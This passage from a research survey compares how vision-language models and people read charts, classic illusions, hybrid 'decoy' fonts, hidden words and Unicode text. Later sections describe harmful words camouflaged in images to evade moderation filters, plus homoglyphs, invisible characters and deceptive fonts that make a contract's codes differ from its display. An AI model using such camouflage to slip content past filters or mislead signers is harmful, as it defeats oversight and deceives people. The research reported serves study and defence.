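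Long's remaining model uses networks trained on photographs, with no chart data. It estimates how different two images look from the difference between a network's internal responses to them. Long compared these estimates with how 18 people had grouped 247 scatter plots, and with people's judgements of simple marks. The estimates matched the groupings better than a standard image-comparison formula that another team had tuned on those scatter plots.

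On simple marks, the method tracked differences in size well but did poorly on shape. People may see a plus sign and a cross as similar because one is the other rotated, but the networks did not score them as similar. For colour, networks with random settings did almost as well as trained ones, so training on photographs had helped little. A designer might use the method to check whether a change in the data will be visible on a chart, but it predicts neither the size nor the direction of a misreading.

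### Predicting where people look

A note explaining a cut-off axis helps only readers who notice it. *Simulation, Representation, and Automation* (Shin, 2024) describes Scanner Deeply, a network that predicts where people will look on a chart. Shin collected more than 10,000 chart images from the web and paid online workers to look at charts for seven seconds each while software estimated their gaze from their webcams. Webcam tracking is noisy, so Shin filtered and blurred the recorded points before training the network on them.

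Given a new chart, Scanner Deeply produces a heat map of the places likely to attract attention. Its predictions put more weight on distinctive areas of the chart, while those of general-purpose gaze models put more weight on text. Shin found that training on charts could improve predictions.

A heat map can suggest why readers might make an error. If the axis numbers attract almost no attention, for instance, readers may be judging by the bars alone. But the map doesn't predict the size or direction of an error, or whether readers will disagree. After each chart, Shin's participants only had to identify its type, and someone looking for a particular value would probably look elsewhere. People can also look straight at an axis and misread it.

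### Asking a model to play different readers

Readers may also disagree about what a chart shows, even if its design has no obvious fault. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (Chan, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that looks for such disagreement by having VLMs play the roles of different readers.

A model first describes the chart and writes open questions about its visible patterns. The system then selects a varied set of readers suited to the topic from nearly 195,000 written descriptions of people. One describes a government official who is unsure about stricter rules on oil drilling. A vision-language model (VLM) answers each question in the role of each reader and lists the patterns in the chart that support its answer.

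The system then pairs claims from different readers answering the same question, and language models label each pair compatible, opposing or disjoint (about different aspects of the chart). The team calls the shares of the three labels an ambiguity profile. For example, if five readers make two claims each, there are 40 pairs, and four opposing pairs would make the opposing share 10%.

The profile includes no answers from real readers. Chan and colleagues checked the labels against annotations written by people, but that check doesn't show that the simulated readers resemble real ones. The team says the system is not meant to predict how actual audiences will read a chart. At most, it suggests that readers may disagree. The team also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that people generally draw more varied conclusions from bar charts than VLMs do. A profile with little disagreement is therefore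 weak evidence that real readers will agree.

Readers can also agree on a wrong interpretation. If every simulated reader mistakes a falling line on an inverted axis for a decrease, every pair of their claims is compatible. So even if the system flags charts that people read in different ways, it could miss one that misleads everyone in the same way.

(Other models predict how users will rate a whole interface, but a chart can get high ratings and still mislead.)

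### One chart from code to revision

In this invented example, a manager asks a model for a chart showing which of two shops is growing faster. Sales at the North shop rose 20%, from €50,000 to €60,000, and sales at the South shop rose 25%, from €80,000 to €100,000.

The model writes code to plot two pairs of bars. Every value lies between 50 and 100, so the model starts the axis at 40 to make better use of the space. The code runs without errors, and its numbers are correct.

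The plotting program draws only the part of each bar above 40. On the screen, North's bars are 10 and 20 units tall, and South's are 40 and 60. North's second bar is therefore twice as tall as its first, while South's is one and a half times as tall.

With North as group A and South as group B, Long's threshold is (50 × 20 − 80 × 10)/(20 − 10) = 20. The axis starts at 40, above this threshold, so a reader who judges growth by bar height will wrongly choose North. Many readers would still get the answer right by using the axis numbers. Simulated readers might not reveal the problem, because they could all choose North.

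**Revision.** The model can try other starting points for the axis and calculate the growth that a reader would see:

| Axis starts at | North's bars | South's bars | Growth seen, North | Growth seen, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 and 20 | 40 and 60 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 30 and 40 | 60 and 80 | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 50 and 60 | 80 and 100 | 20% | 25% |

Starting the axis at 0 puts the shops in the right order, but four bars still make it hard to see that 25% growth is more than 20%. People in Long's experiment were much worse at comparing percentage changes than absolute rises. A better revision would plot the two growth rates as labeled bars of 20% and 25%, on an axis that starts at 0.

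The model should then render the revised chart and check it the same way, because a revision can cause new misreadings. For example, someone who sees only the growth rates might think the two shops are about the same size, so the model could add each shop's sales under its name.

The original chart would have been fine if the manager had asked which shop added more sales, because South's rise is twice as tall as North's wherever the axis starts.

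## Visual illusions and the question of how things look

Classic visual illusions can be used to check a model's predictions of how people will see an image. Psychologists have been asking people about some of these figures since the nineteenth century, and the recorded answers differ from what you get by measuring the figures with a ruler or counting pixels. Most charts have no record of what readers conclude from them, so predictions about them can't be checked this way.

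Illusions are an unusually clear test because how a figure looks to people differs from how it is actually drawn, so a model's reply shows which of the two it described. On an ordinary picture, the two usually match. However, the famous illusions appear all over the web next to their explanations, so a model may have read both answers and not need to look at the picture. Much of the recent research tries to prevent this.

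### Three figures

In the Müller-Lyer figure, the line whose fins spread out beyond its ends looks longer. In the Ebbinghaus figure, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small discs looks bigger than the one surrounded by large discs. The fins and discs are called inducers because they produce the effect. Without them, the two lines look equal, and so do the two circles.

In the checker shadow illusion, a cylinder standing on a chequered board casts a shadow across it. Square A is a dark square outside the shadow, and square B is a light square inside it. They have exactly the same pixel values, but A looks darker. The usual explanation is that people allow for the shadow and judge the colour of the board itself, which works well in real rooms.

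Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this figure in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* to show why illusions matter for communication. Two people looking at the board will both take "the darker square" to mean A. A model that relies on pixel values finds no darker square, so it can't identify the one they mean.

### Networks that share illusions and models that have read about them

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs responded to brightness and size illusions much as people do. One proposed reason is that brains and networks both have to pick out the informative parts of a picture, such as edges, and may take the same shortcuts. The review also describes a 2021 study in which Kubota and colleagues trained networks on human judgements of illusions. These networks came close to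 the human answers and sometimes exaggerated the effect.

In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) trained image-only networks to identify the darker of two rectangles, using 6,000 pictures without illusions. The networks scored above 95% on new pictures of the same kind but did worse on illusions. They had never processed text, so reading about illusions can't explain these results.

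In an early study from 2023, Zhang and colleagues put 1,600 questions, built from 100 images, to 12 vision-language models from four families. Many of the models couldn't tell that two objects were identical even in a plain picture. But larger models gave the human answer more often, and Mao and colleagues later saw the same trend in two of those families. This raised the hope that models might come to see more like people simply by getting larger, although each trend rested on only a few model sizes.

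Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, cast doubt on that reading by testing eight models on ten well-known illusions and on a look-alike of each that contained no illusion. One look-alike was a Müller-Lyer figure whose lines really do have very different lengths, and another was an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were the best at recognising the real illusions, but they also reported most of the look-alikes as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion. They also reported illusions in some of the simple control images.

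Ullman scored only the answers and tested no people, reasonably assuming that they would recognise a duck. In *IllusionBench+*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did test people, but only two. GPT-4o correctly answered 50% of the true-or-false questions about 19 edited versions of classic figures, no better than guessing, while both people answered all of them correctly. GPT-4o scored 77% on the unedited classics.

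GPT-4o's explanations also suggest that it recognised the figures. In a supplement to the colour study, Mao (2025) asked it to explain images from IllusionVQA, an earlier illusion test, and 59.3% of the explanations included phrases like "well-known" or "famous".

### Genuine and fake illusions

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) turned the look-alike idea into a controlled test. They chose 15 types of illusion and drew two versions of each, differing slightly in angle or colour. Each genuine illusion had a fake partner that kept the inducers but made the difference real. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the left circle both looks and is bigger. Every genuine and fake image also had a control without the inducers.

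The team asked two multiple-choice questions about each image, which circle is bigger and which appears bigger, with instructions explaining the difference. For a genuine illusion, the correct answers might be "the same size" and "the left one". For its fake counterpart, the correct answer to both questions is "the left one".

As a check on the drawings, 52 people answered the same questions about a representative 68 of the images. Only the Ponzo illusion failed. It is supposed to make two equal lines look unequal, but only 28.9% of participants saw a difference in the team's drawing. Removing the Ponzo images left 112 images of 14 types, made up of 28 genuine illusions, 28 fakes and 56 controls.

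| | Genuine illusions, both answers right | Matching fakes, both answers right | Matching fakes, only appearance right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 14.3% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 60.7% | 0.0% | 94.1% |
| People | 62.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The human row uses the most common answer to each question. A score of 62.5% therefore means that the most common answers about appearance and measurement were both right for 10 of the 16 genuine illusions that people saw and the team kept. For the other six, the most common answers were right about how the figure looked but wrong about the measurement. People were almost certain to be right about appearance, because the team had dropped the figure that didn't fool them.

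GPT-4o's answers on the fakes suggest that it doesn't understand the figures better than people do, although it seems to on the genuine illusions alone. For each model, the team counted only the fakes whose genuine partner the model had got completely right, which left 21 for GPT-4o. It got both answers right on 3 of them. On 17, it correctly said which shape appeared bigger, longer or darker, but wrongly said that the two were actually the same.

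Recalling a famous figure would produce this pattern. Suppose a model has learned from web pages that the circles in the Ebbinghaus figure look different but are the same size. It can answer both questions correctly on any genuine Ebbinghaus figure by repeating that sentence, without comparing the circles. On the fake, the same sentence is right about appearance but wrong about size. A model that had measured the circles would have got the size right, and so would one that saw the figure as people do, since people had no trouble with the fakes.

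The control images support this explanation better for GPT-4o than for Claude 3.5. When the inducers were removed from the fakes, GPT-4o's score rose from 14.3% to 52.4%, so the familiar surroundings had caused many of its errors. Claude's score rose only from 0% to 11.8%. It still called plainly different shapes the same size or colour when nothing around them suggested an illusion. The team suggests that Claude may have been generally biased towards answering "same", or that it associated even the bare controls with illusions. Claude's figures come from only 17 images, which makes it hard to conclude more.

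### Making the difference real on a larger scale

Newer models made the same mistake. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, drew 870 images of 27 illusions and altered each one at ten strengths, so that the apparent difference became real. To get credit, a model had to answer both a question and its opposite correctly, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones.

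Some of that fall could come from difficulty seeing the alteration, so the team ran the same comparison without the inducers. GPT-5 fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, a loss of 44 points, compared with 87 points with the inducers, for a ratio of 1.97. A ratio well above 1 suggests the model is relying on memory, because the loss is larger when the famous pattern is present. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of 1.01, and a small Qwen model had 0.13, which the team attributed to weak vision. Recall doesn't explain every model's errors, but it appears to explain most of GPT-5's.

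The team also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's score rose 64 points on altered size illusions but fell 84 points on the originals, so the instruction seems mainly to have replaced one default answer with the other. Many models kept giving the memorised answer even when the alteration was well beyond the size that people noticed about 95% of the time.

### One question at eight levels of instruction

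The most detailed of these studies uses answers that two newer models gave in October 2026. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 25 illusions in three conditions: the illusion itself, a version with the inducers reversed, and a control image without inducers. Each condition had four drawings of each illusion, with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

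Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. For two lines in a Müller-Lyer figure, they run like this:

| Level | What the prompt does |
|---|---|
| −1 | States falsely that one line is slightly longer, then asks which looks longer |
| 0 | Asks which line looks longer |
| 1 | Adds a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | Asks which line is actually longer |
| 3 | Says that the figure is an illusion, then asks which looks longer |
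| 4 | Says that it is an illusion of length |
| 5 | Gives the illusion's name |
| 6 | Says that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer even so |

Only the level 2 questions are about the physical fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were each tested with thinking (reasoning before the answer) off and on, making four settings. With three wordings per level and 16 repetitions, each setting gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 one-word answers, or 460,800 across all four.

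A plain count of illusion answers would be misleading. A model might prefer the word "top", and "even so, which looks longer?" practically invites it to pick a side. For the 13 illusions where the answer is one of two sides, Watanabe therefore used the measure

D = (answers naming the illusion's side) / (all answers naming a side),

pooled over the normal and reversed images. Suppose a model always says "top". On 100 normal images where the inducers make the top line look longer, all its answers count for the illusion. On the 100 reversed images the inducers favour the bottom line, so all its answers count against it. D is then 100/200 = 0.5, and the preference for "top" has cancelled out. To score above 0.5, a model has to change sides when the inducers do.

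The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether a still picture seems to move. Reversal doesn't help with these because the expected answer stays the same. Watanabe instead subtracted the share of illusion answers on the control images from the share on the illusions, so a model that answers "yes, it moves" for every image scores zero.

When asked for the physical fact, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Sonnet gave it in under 1% of cases with or without thinking, and Haiku in 3% with thinking and 13% without. They could also detect real differences. When one line or shape in a control image was 10% larger or lighter than the other, Sonnet (with or without thinking) and Haiku with thinking picked the right side at least 99% of the time, while Haiku without thinking did so 77% of the time.

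When asked about appearance, the models gave the illusion answers again, even when they were told the truth. At level 6, Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.85 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.96). On the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and checker shadow figures, D was 1.00, so every answer that named a side followed the inducers. Across both kinds of question, the stimulus clearly drove an effect in 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with thinking, compared with 13 for Sonnet without thinking, 14 for Haiku with thinking and 6 for Haiku without it.

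Even a false statement had little effect on which side the models named. When Watanabe told them that the line on the other side was longer, 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side still matched the illusion. On control images, where nothing in the picture contradicted the statement, Sonnet's answers usually agreed with it.

### Where the answer came from the figure's shape

Five figures went differently. Their control images produce no illusion in people, but models gave the illusion answer to them anyway:

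- The Fraser spiral is a set of closed circles that twisted strands make look like a spiral. Without the twist, the models still called it a spiral.
- The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern are still pictures that seem to move or shimmer. The models said in 94% to 100% of answers that the controls did too.
- The Kanizsa triangle is one that people see between three notched discs, although nobody has drawn its edges. With the notches facing outwards there is no triangle to see, but the models reported one at least 90% of the time.
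- The rotating snakes are coiled patterns that seem to turn. All the models said that the control turned as well. Sonnet with thinking could nonetheless tell from the real illusion which way people would see it turn (D = 0.99 at the neutral level), while Haiku named one direction regardless.

In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they named the illusion and its typical answer before replying, so recall still looks like the best explanation for their answers on these figures.

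The results for the other illusions are harder to interpret. A model could follow the inducers because its vision is subject to something like the human effect, or because it has learned a general rule, such as "a circle among small discs looks bigger", and applies it correctly to new drawings. Watanabe says the data can't distinguish between these explanations. A rule that works on new layouts would be enough to predict how figures look to viewers, and would be much better for this than a memorised sentence about one figure.

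But the study collected no human data. The expected direction of each illusion comes from the perception literature, and some of the new drawings may fool people less than the originals, or not at all. For example, Sonnet's answers on the Ponzo figure didn't follow the inducers at level 6. That could be an error by the model or a weak drawing, like the one that failed to fool people in the test by Shinozaki and colleagues. D also gives only a direction, so a designer can't tell from a score of 1.00 whether viewers will see one circle as 2% or 20% bigger, or how many of them will.

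Watanabe's experiment also doesn't test images that combine a real difference with the famous surroundings, the case where GPT-4o and GPT-5 had failed. Its real 10% differences appeared only in control images, with the inducers removed. It is still unknown whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 would notice that a fake illusion is fake.

### Illusions in photographs

Line drawings are also easier than most things people look at. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs that fool people, such as one of a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Three annotators first confirmed that each picture gave them the expected wrong impression. On more than 3,000 questions about what is really there and why the picture misleads, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% without extended thinking.

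The team also asked models to describe the pictures, and checked whether each description gave the human impression of the illusion or the facts about it. Depending on the model, roughly 30% to 60% of the descriptions gave neither. Most of these kept to safe details and left out the part that causes the illusion. A designer who asks how viewers will see a photograph would then get an accurate description that doesn't mention the illusion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training encourages this, because a grader who looks only for mistakes will find none.

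### A competition that rewards the measured answer

Researchers who call a model "robust" to illusions usually mean that it gives the measured answer. The DataCV Workshop (2026) at CVPR 2026, a large computer vision conference, ran a challenge on this kind of robustness. Entrants had to get an existing model, without training it, to answer yes-or-no questions about classic illusions. The images included originals and altered versions like those of Sun and colleagues, and the score was the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

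Averaging the scores on the original and altered images stops a model from scoring well by recall. A model that always says "yes, they are the same size" gets 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered images, which averages to 50%. But a person who answers a size question by appearance also averages 50%. That person says "no" to the original, because the circles look different, and "no" to the altered version, because they are different, scoring 0% and 100%.

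Many entrants tried to weaken the illusion before the model answered. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt. For one kind of Ebbinghaus figure, a program picks out the two orange circles by colour and deletes everything else. It then flips the left half of the picture and lays it, half transparent, over the right half. The overlaid circles form a clean disc if they are equal and leave a visible ring if they are not. For colour illusions, the program can cut out the two patches and place them side by side on neutral grey.

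With these changes, plus tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.48% on the official test set, compared with 56.67% for a simple version of the system. The top score on the leaderboard in *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is much lower, at 71.67%, so the two figures may not come from the same round. Guo and colleagues scored 69.05% without altering the pictures, by prompting the model to ignore the background, avoid estimating lengths and argue against its own first answer.

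In the winning entry, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave a Gemini model tools for drawing lines on the image and enlarging parts of it. When asked whether a line was straight, the model usually drew a perfectly straight reference line in the right place. It then often said the original line was straight, even though that line visibly curved away from the reference line. Wang and Wang blame the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one.

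The challenge addresses a real fault, since a useful model has to see differences that exist. But the methods that work best remove information a designer needs. The surrounding discs make the circle look bigger, so once a program deletes them, the picture no longer shows how the original will look. A system could therefore get full marks in this competition without being able to answer questions about appearance.

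### What each training target does to an adviser

Suppose a designer puts the same grey button on a white panel and on a black one, and asks a model whether the two buttons will look alike. They won't, because grey looks darker against white than against black.

A model trained only on measurements will classify the buttons as matching, which is correct for the colour codes in the file but not for how the buttons look on screen. A model trained only on human answers will correctly flag that they look different, but it may also answer no if the designer asks whether the two colour codes are the same. The designer can't tell from its answers whether to correct a mistake in the file or compensate for the background.

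Mao and colleagues tried both targets, and then a mixture, on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model. Their dataset has 19,000 realistic colour images, half with an illusion and half without. In the contrast and stripe illusions, equal colours look different because of the background or because of dark stripes. In the filter illusions, a tint covers a photograph and, for instance, a shirt looks red although none of its pixels are red. The team had 241 people judge the images, five to each image, and counted an image as an illusion if it fooled most of the five.

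After training on measured answers, the model gave the measured answer more than 90% of the time on contrast and stripe illusions. Training on human answers had a weaker effect, so imitating people seems to be harder, at least for a model this small.

For the mixture, the team trained the model on both kinds of answer and had each question say which it wanted. Questions that began "based on pixel values" came with the measured answer, and questions that began "based on human perception" came with the human one. These are the results on illusion images:

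| Illusion | Asked about pixels: measured answer, before and after training | Asked about perception: human answer, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 35.4% → 83.9% | 37.4% → 79.0% |
| Stripe | 30.3% → 84.5% | 40.1% → 76.7% |
| Filter | 20.0% → 68.0% | 64.6% → 82.3% |

Before training, the wording of the question made almost no difference to the answers. After training, a single model could tell the designer both that the buttons match and that they won't look like they match. This is good evidence that the two targets conflict only when it is unclear which one the question is about.

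This does not yet show that the model is a dependable adviser, because the test images came from the same generator as the training images and the table covers only images that do fool people. A model could do well on contrast and stripe illusions by learning to answer "the same" whenever a question mentions pixels and "different" whenever it mentions people. The illusion-free half of the dataset should make that less likely, but a developer would also need to check the model's answers on those images and on fakes like those of Shinozaki and colleagues.

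A still harder check uses two circles whose sizes differ by just enough to cancel the illusion, so that they look equal. A model that recites the usual answer, that the circles look different but are the same size, would be wrong about both their appearance and their actual sizes. Type designers routinely make this kind of correction, drawing a round "O" slightly taller than a flat-topped "H" so that the two letters look the same height.

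## Lettering and characters that people and models read differently

People and models can read different words in the same place for two unrelated reasons. Sometimes they get the same pixels but pick out different letters. At other times the model reads character codes, while the person sees the shapes that software draws for those codes. They should still agree about text more easily than about lines and colours, which can look different from how they measure, because a printed word usually has one correct reading.

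### Fine outlines and soft shading

Spatial frequency measures how often a picture changes from light to dark and back across a given width. Thin outlines have a high spatial frequency, and broad, soft shading has a low one. For a viewer, the useful unit is cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the field of view. People with normal sight can make out patterns of up to about 30 cycles per degree and are most sensitive to about 2 to 5.

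Suppose a letter has thin outlines that repeat every 0.5 millimetres and shading that repeats every 10 millimetres. From half a metre away, the outlines have a frequency of about 17 cycles per degree and the shading 0.9, so both are visible. From two metres, both frequencies are four times as high, so the outlines, at 70, are too fine to see, and the shading, at 3.5, is where the eye is most sensitive.

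Image files have a similar limit because each cycle needs at least two pixels. An image 512 pixels wide can hold 256 cycles across its width, while one 64 pixels wide can hold 32. Shrinking an image to an eighth of its width therefore has much the same effect as moving eight times as far away.

A hybrid image combines the coarse part of one picture with the fine part of another, so what people see depends on how far away they are. The best-known example looks like Albert Einstein from close up and Marilyn Monroe from across the room. In July 2026, the type company Mixfont applied the idea to lettering with *Decoy Font*, which puts two letters in each position, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. In the company's main example, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

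Mixfont expected people to read the shading in Decoy Font and AI models to read the outlines. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI*, Mixfont founder Eric Lu showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 an image with "sleep early" in the shading. Both models answered "binge shows", the phrase in the outlines.

Not everyone sees the shading first, though. Users of the forum Hacker News described what they saw in *Decoy Font*, a thread that ray__ opened that month. One saw only the outlines until squinting hard, and another read the outlines first with reading glasses on and the shading first without them. A model that reports only the outlines therefore matches what some people see close to the screen, but it misses a text that they would find by stepping back.

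### What people and models read on DecoyBench

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) uses the font in a test called DecoyBench. Each of its 300 images contains two overlapping English phrases of the same length, about four words on average. Ten people typed whatever they could read, with no time limit and from any distance. Two of them viewed each image, at both 512 by 512 and 64 by 64 pixels.

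The team gave the same images to GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. In one prompt, they asked for all the text. In the other, they explained that there were two overlapping phrases and told the model to read the outlines first, then the shading as if the image were blurred. They counted an answer only if the whole phrase was right.

| Image size | Layer | People | Six models, either prompt |
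|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | Outlines | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| 512 × 512 | Shading | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 × 64 | Outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 | Shading | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

At the larger size, people read both phrases in 96.0% of the images. No model read the phrase in the shading in more than 1% of them, even with the detailed prompt. That prompt made the Gemini models give two phrases much more often, but they usually made up the second one. In some answers, a model got a few letters of the shading right and guessed the rest, so it was detecting at least a little of the phrase.

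The people had some help from their instructions, which mentioned that an image might contain more than one text, and from the small versions they also saw, where only the shading is legible. But the detailed prompt gave the models a stronger hint than these instructions did, and a difference in wording could hardly explain a gap of 95 points.

### Where the failure lies

The reversal at 64 pixels shows that the models can recognise soft letters, because they read them almost perfectly in the small images. The large images also contain the information, because the small ones are shrunken copies of them and shrinking an image only discards detail. The models must therefore lose the shading somewhere between the pixels and the answer.

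It is less clear that the outlines cause the failure, because the team never tested the shading on its own at 512 pixels. The models might fail on large blurry letters even with nothing drawn over them. The test also can't show whether the failure comes from the image encoder or the language model.

İncidelen and colleagues did not test the companies' flagship models or let any model edit the images. Informal tests in ray__'s thread suggest that stronger models do better, but only with a hint. Several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol read both layers when told there was a hidden message. In one comparison with that kind of hint, GPT-5.6 found the second text, Gemini found part of it, and Claude found none of it.

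These users mostly tried Mixfont's own examples, which were already online with their solutions. One answer named the font, so recall or a web search may have helped. Another user's Gemini model gave the shaded phrase in the "day dream" image as "DAY DREAMS", which is one letter too long for the picture.

A model that can edit images could solve the problem by shrinking the picture, but it has to recognise that this would help. Mixfont's *Ghost Font*, an earlier experiment, writes its message in moving dots. Mixfont gave the videos to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which could write code to analyse them. Both models reported a decoy message and struggled to find the real one until someone told them exactly which technique to look for. Decoy Font uses still images, which are easier to decode than moving text, so tools may help more with it. Lu told Dezeen that models might read Decoy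 Font easily within a few months.

### Words hidden in scenes

The same weakness appears in pictures that look like ordinary scenes. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) built HC-Bench from 112 AI-generated scenes, half with a hidden word and half with a hidden object such as a face or a cat. They tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. When asked directly, none found more than 5.36% of either the words or the objects. Even when they named the hidden content and asked the models whether it was there, the highest score was 10.71%.

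Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised every model's score to between 91% and 100%. Changing the brightness and contrast as a substitute for squinting almost always failed. HC-Bench has no control images without hidden content, so the scores don't measure how often a model would report an object that isn't there. The lack of controls matters less for words, because the answer had to match the hidden word exactly.

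For content moderation, the gap means that a person may see a message that an automatic filter misses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* with CamHarmTI, a set of more than 4,500 posts. Each post pairs text with an image that hides a word, and the word makes the text harmful. In some images, objects such as shells spell out the word. In others, the layout of a whole scene suggests its letters, or slight changes in brightness form them.

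Four people who knew to look for a word found it in 95.75% to 98.25% of the images, depending on the type of image. GPT-4o read every word when it appeared in plain black text on white. It read 90.6% of the words made of objects, but only 6.8% of those formed by brightness and 0.3% of those formed by the layout of a scene. None of the 12 models scored above 2.1% on words formed by scene layout.

This gap comes partly from how the team selected the images. One selection score compared how well text-recognition software read the original image and a shrunken copy, and the team then checked that people could read the hidden words. The gap was therefore measured on images chosen to be hard for software but legible to people. Someone trying to get past a filter would choose images in much the same way, but the gap is likely to be smaller when text is hard for software by accident.

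People are also less reliable when they don't know that a word is there. Another 114 people, who weren't told about hidden words, each judged whether six of the posts were harmful. All six were, so someone who flagged everything would have scored 100%. Participants got 64% to 89% right, depending on the type of image and the device. Phone users did better than desktop users on all three image types, which fits the idea that coarse patterns are easier to see on a small screen, although only 17 people used desktops.

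Training experiments suggest that the image encoder is the main cause. Training only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not its language model, on 500 posts of each type raised the model's score from 0.5% to 89.3% on scene layouts and from 4.9% to 76.4% on brightness. Training only the encoder's early layers worked almost as well. By contrast, adding three worked examples to the prompts of other models made almost no difference.

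Since the language model stayed the same, the gain must have come from what the encoder passed to it. But the training and test posts came from the same dataset, so the trained encoder might do worse on other kinds of hidden lettering.

### Reading an image at several sizes

A simple remedy is to give the model the image at full size and at several smaller sizes, and collect all the text it finds. With the plain prompt on DecoyBench, Claude Sonnet 5 read the outlines in 98.7% of the large images and the shading in all the small ones. Combining its two answers would therefore give both phrases for 98.7% of the images, while people read both in 96.0% from the large images alone.

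No single smaller size suits every picture. The hidden words in HC-Bench fill much of the scene, but a soft-edged word in the corner of a poster could disappear before the image reached 128 pixels. A developer can cover a range of sizes by repeatedly halving the width and height. Each copy has a quarter as many pixels as the one before, so the copies together add only about a third to the original pixel count.

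The image size at which the model finds a text also roughly indicates who will read it. If the model finds a phrase only in a copy an eighth as wide as the original, people will probably read that phrase most easily from a good distance. This doesn't show a designer which phrase people will notice first. The participants in DecoyBench had unlimited time and knew that there might be a second text, so their answers show what people can read when they look for it.

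### When the codes and the screen disagree

Decoy Font misleads a model only if the model sees the text as an image. On a web page, the letters keep their ordinary character codes, so a model that reads the page's text gets the typed message without having to separate the layers. The second mechanism instead misleads a model that reads the text, because the character codes differ from what the screen shows.

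Computers store text as a series of numbers from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code. To display the text, software looks up each code in a font, which contains a drawing for it. A sighted person sees only the drawings. A language model given the text as a file usually gets only the codes, which a program called a tokenizer groups into the pieces that the model works with. Codes and drawings can disagree like this:

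| Cause | What the codes contain | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character | "pay" with a Cyrillic а | pay |
| Invisible character | "pay" with an extra character between two letters | pay |
| Font that misrepresents text | The codes for one word | The letters of another word |

A search for "pay" in Latin letters won't find a version with a lookalike Cyrillic letter. Forged web addresses can use the same substitution. Invisible characters often have legitimate uses. Persian uses one to stop neighbouring letters from joining, and Khmer uses another to mark where words end.

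Models can also produce unusual characters without being asked. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2025, when the education company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The characters looked like ordinary spaces, and people took them for a hidden watermark. OpenAI described them as a side effect of training.

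Characters that people can't see can affect what a model learns. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) worked with 121 invisible characters that ten tokenizers recognised and that survived six common procedures for cleaning training data. Models trained on documents marked with these characters reproduced the sequences often enough for the team to detect that the documents had been used in training.

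Look-alike characters don't always mislead models. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a standard mathematics question even after the team changed nearly every character, making it hard for people to read. The team thinks the question was in the models' training data and the models restored the original wording. When given a slightly different variant of the textbook question, ChatGPT answered the textbook version. As with famous illusions, a correct answer may come from memory and be weak evidence of what the model can read.

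### Two correct readings of one contract

Fonts can cause a more serious disagreement. A document can carry its own fonts to keep its layout the same on every computer, and such a font can draw one letter for another letter's code. *Noroboto*, a 2026 article from the legal software maker Tritium, describes tests on contracts with fonts like this. In one contract, the governing-law clause showed "Maryland" on the screen, while the codes spelled "Delaware". Every AI platform the team tried answered "Delaware" when given the Word file, and most did so with the PDF.

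In that contract, the person reads the shapes correctly and the model reads the codes correctly. Better eyesight or a more capable language model wouldn't make their readings agree, because the shapes and the codes spell different texts. On DecoyBench, by contrast, the model misses something that is present in the pixels it was given.

Whether the displayed word or the stored one matters depends on the question. A person signing the contract relies on the word on the screen, so a model that answers "Delaware" is wrong about what the signer thinks the contract says, though it is right about what a search of the file will find. A blind person using a screen reader, however, will also hear "Delaware", because the software reads text aloud from its codes.

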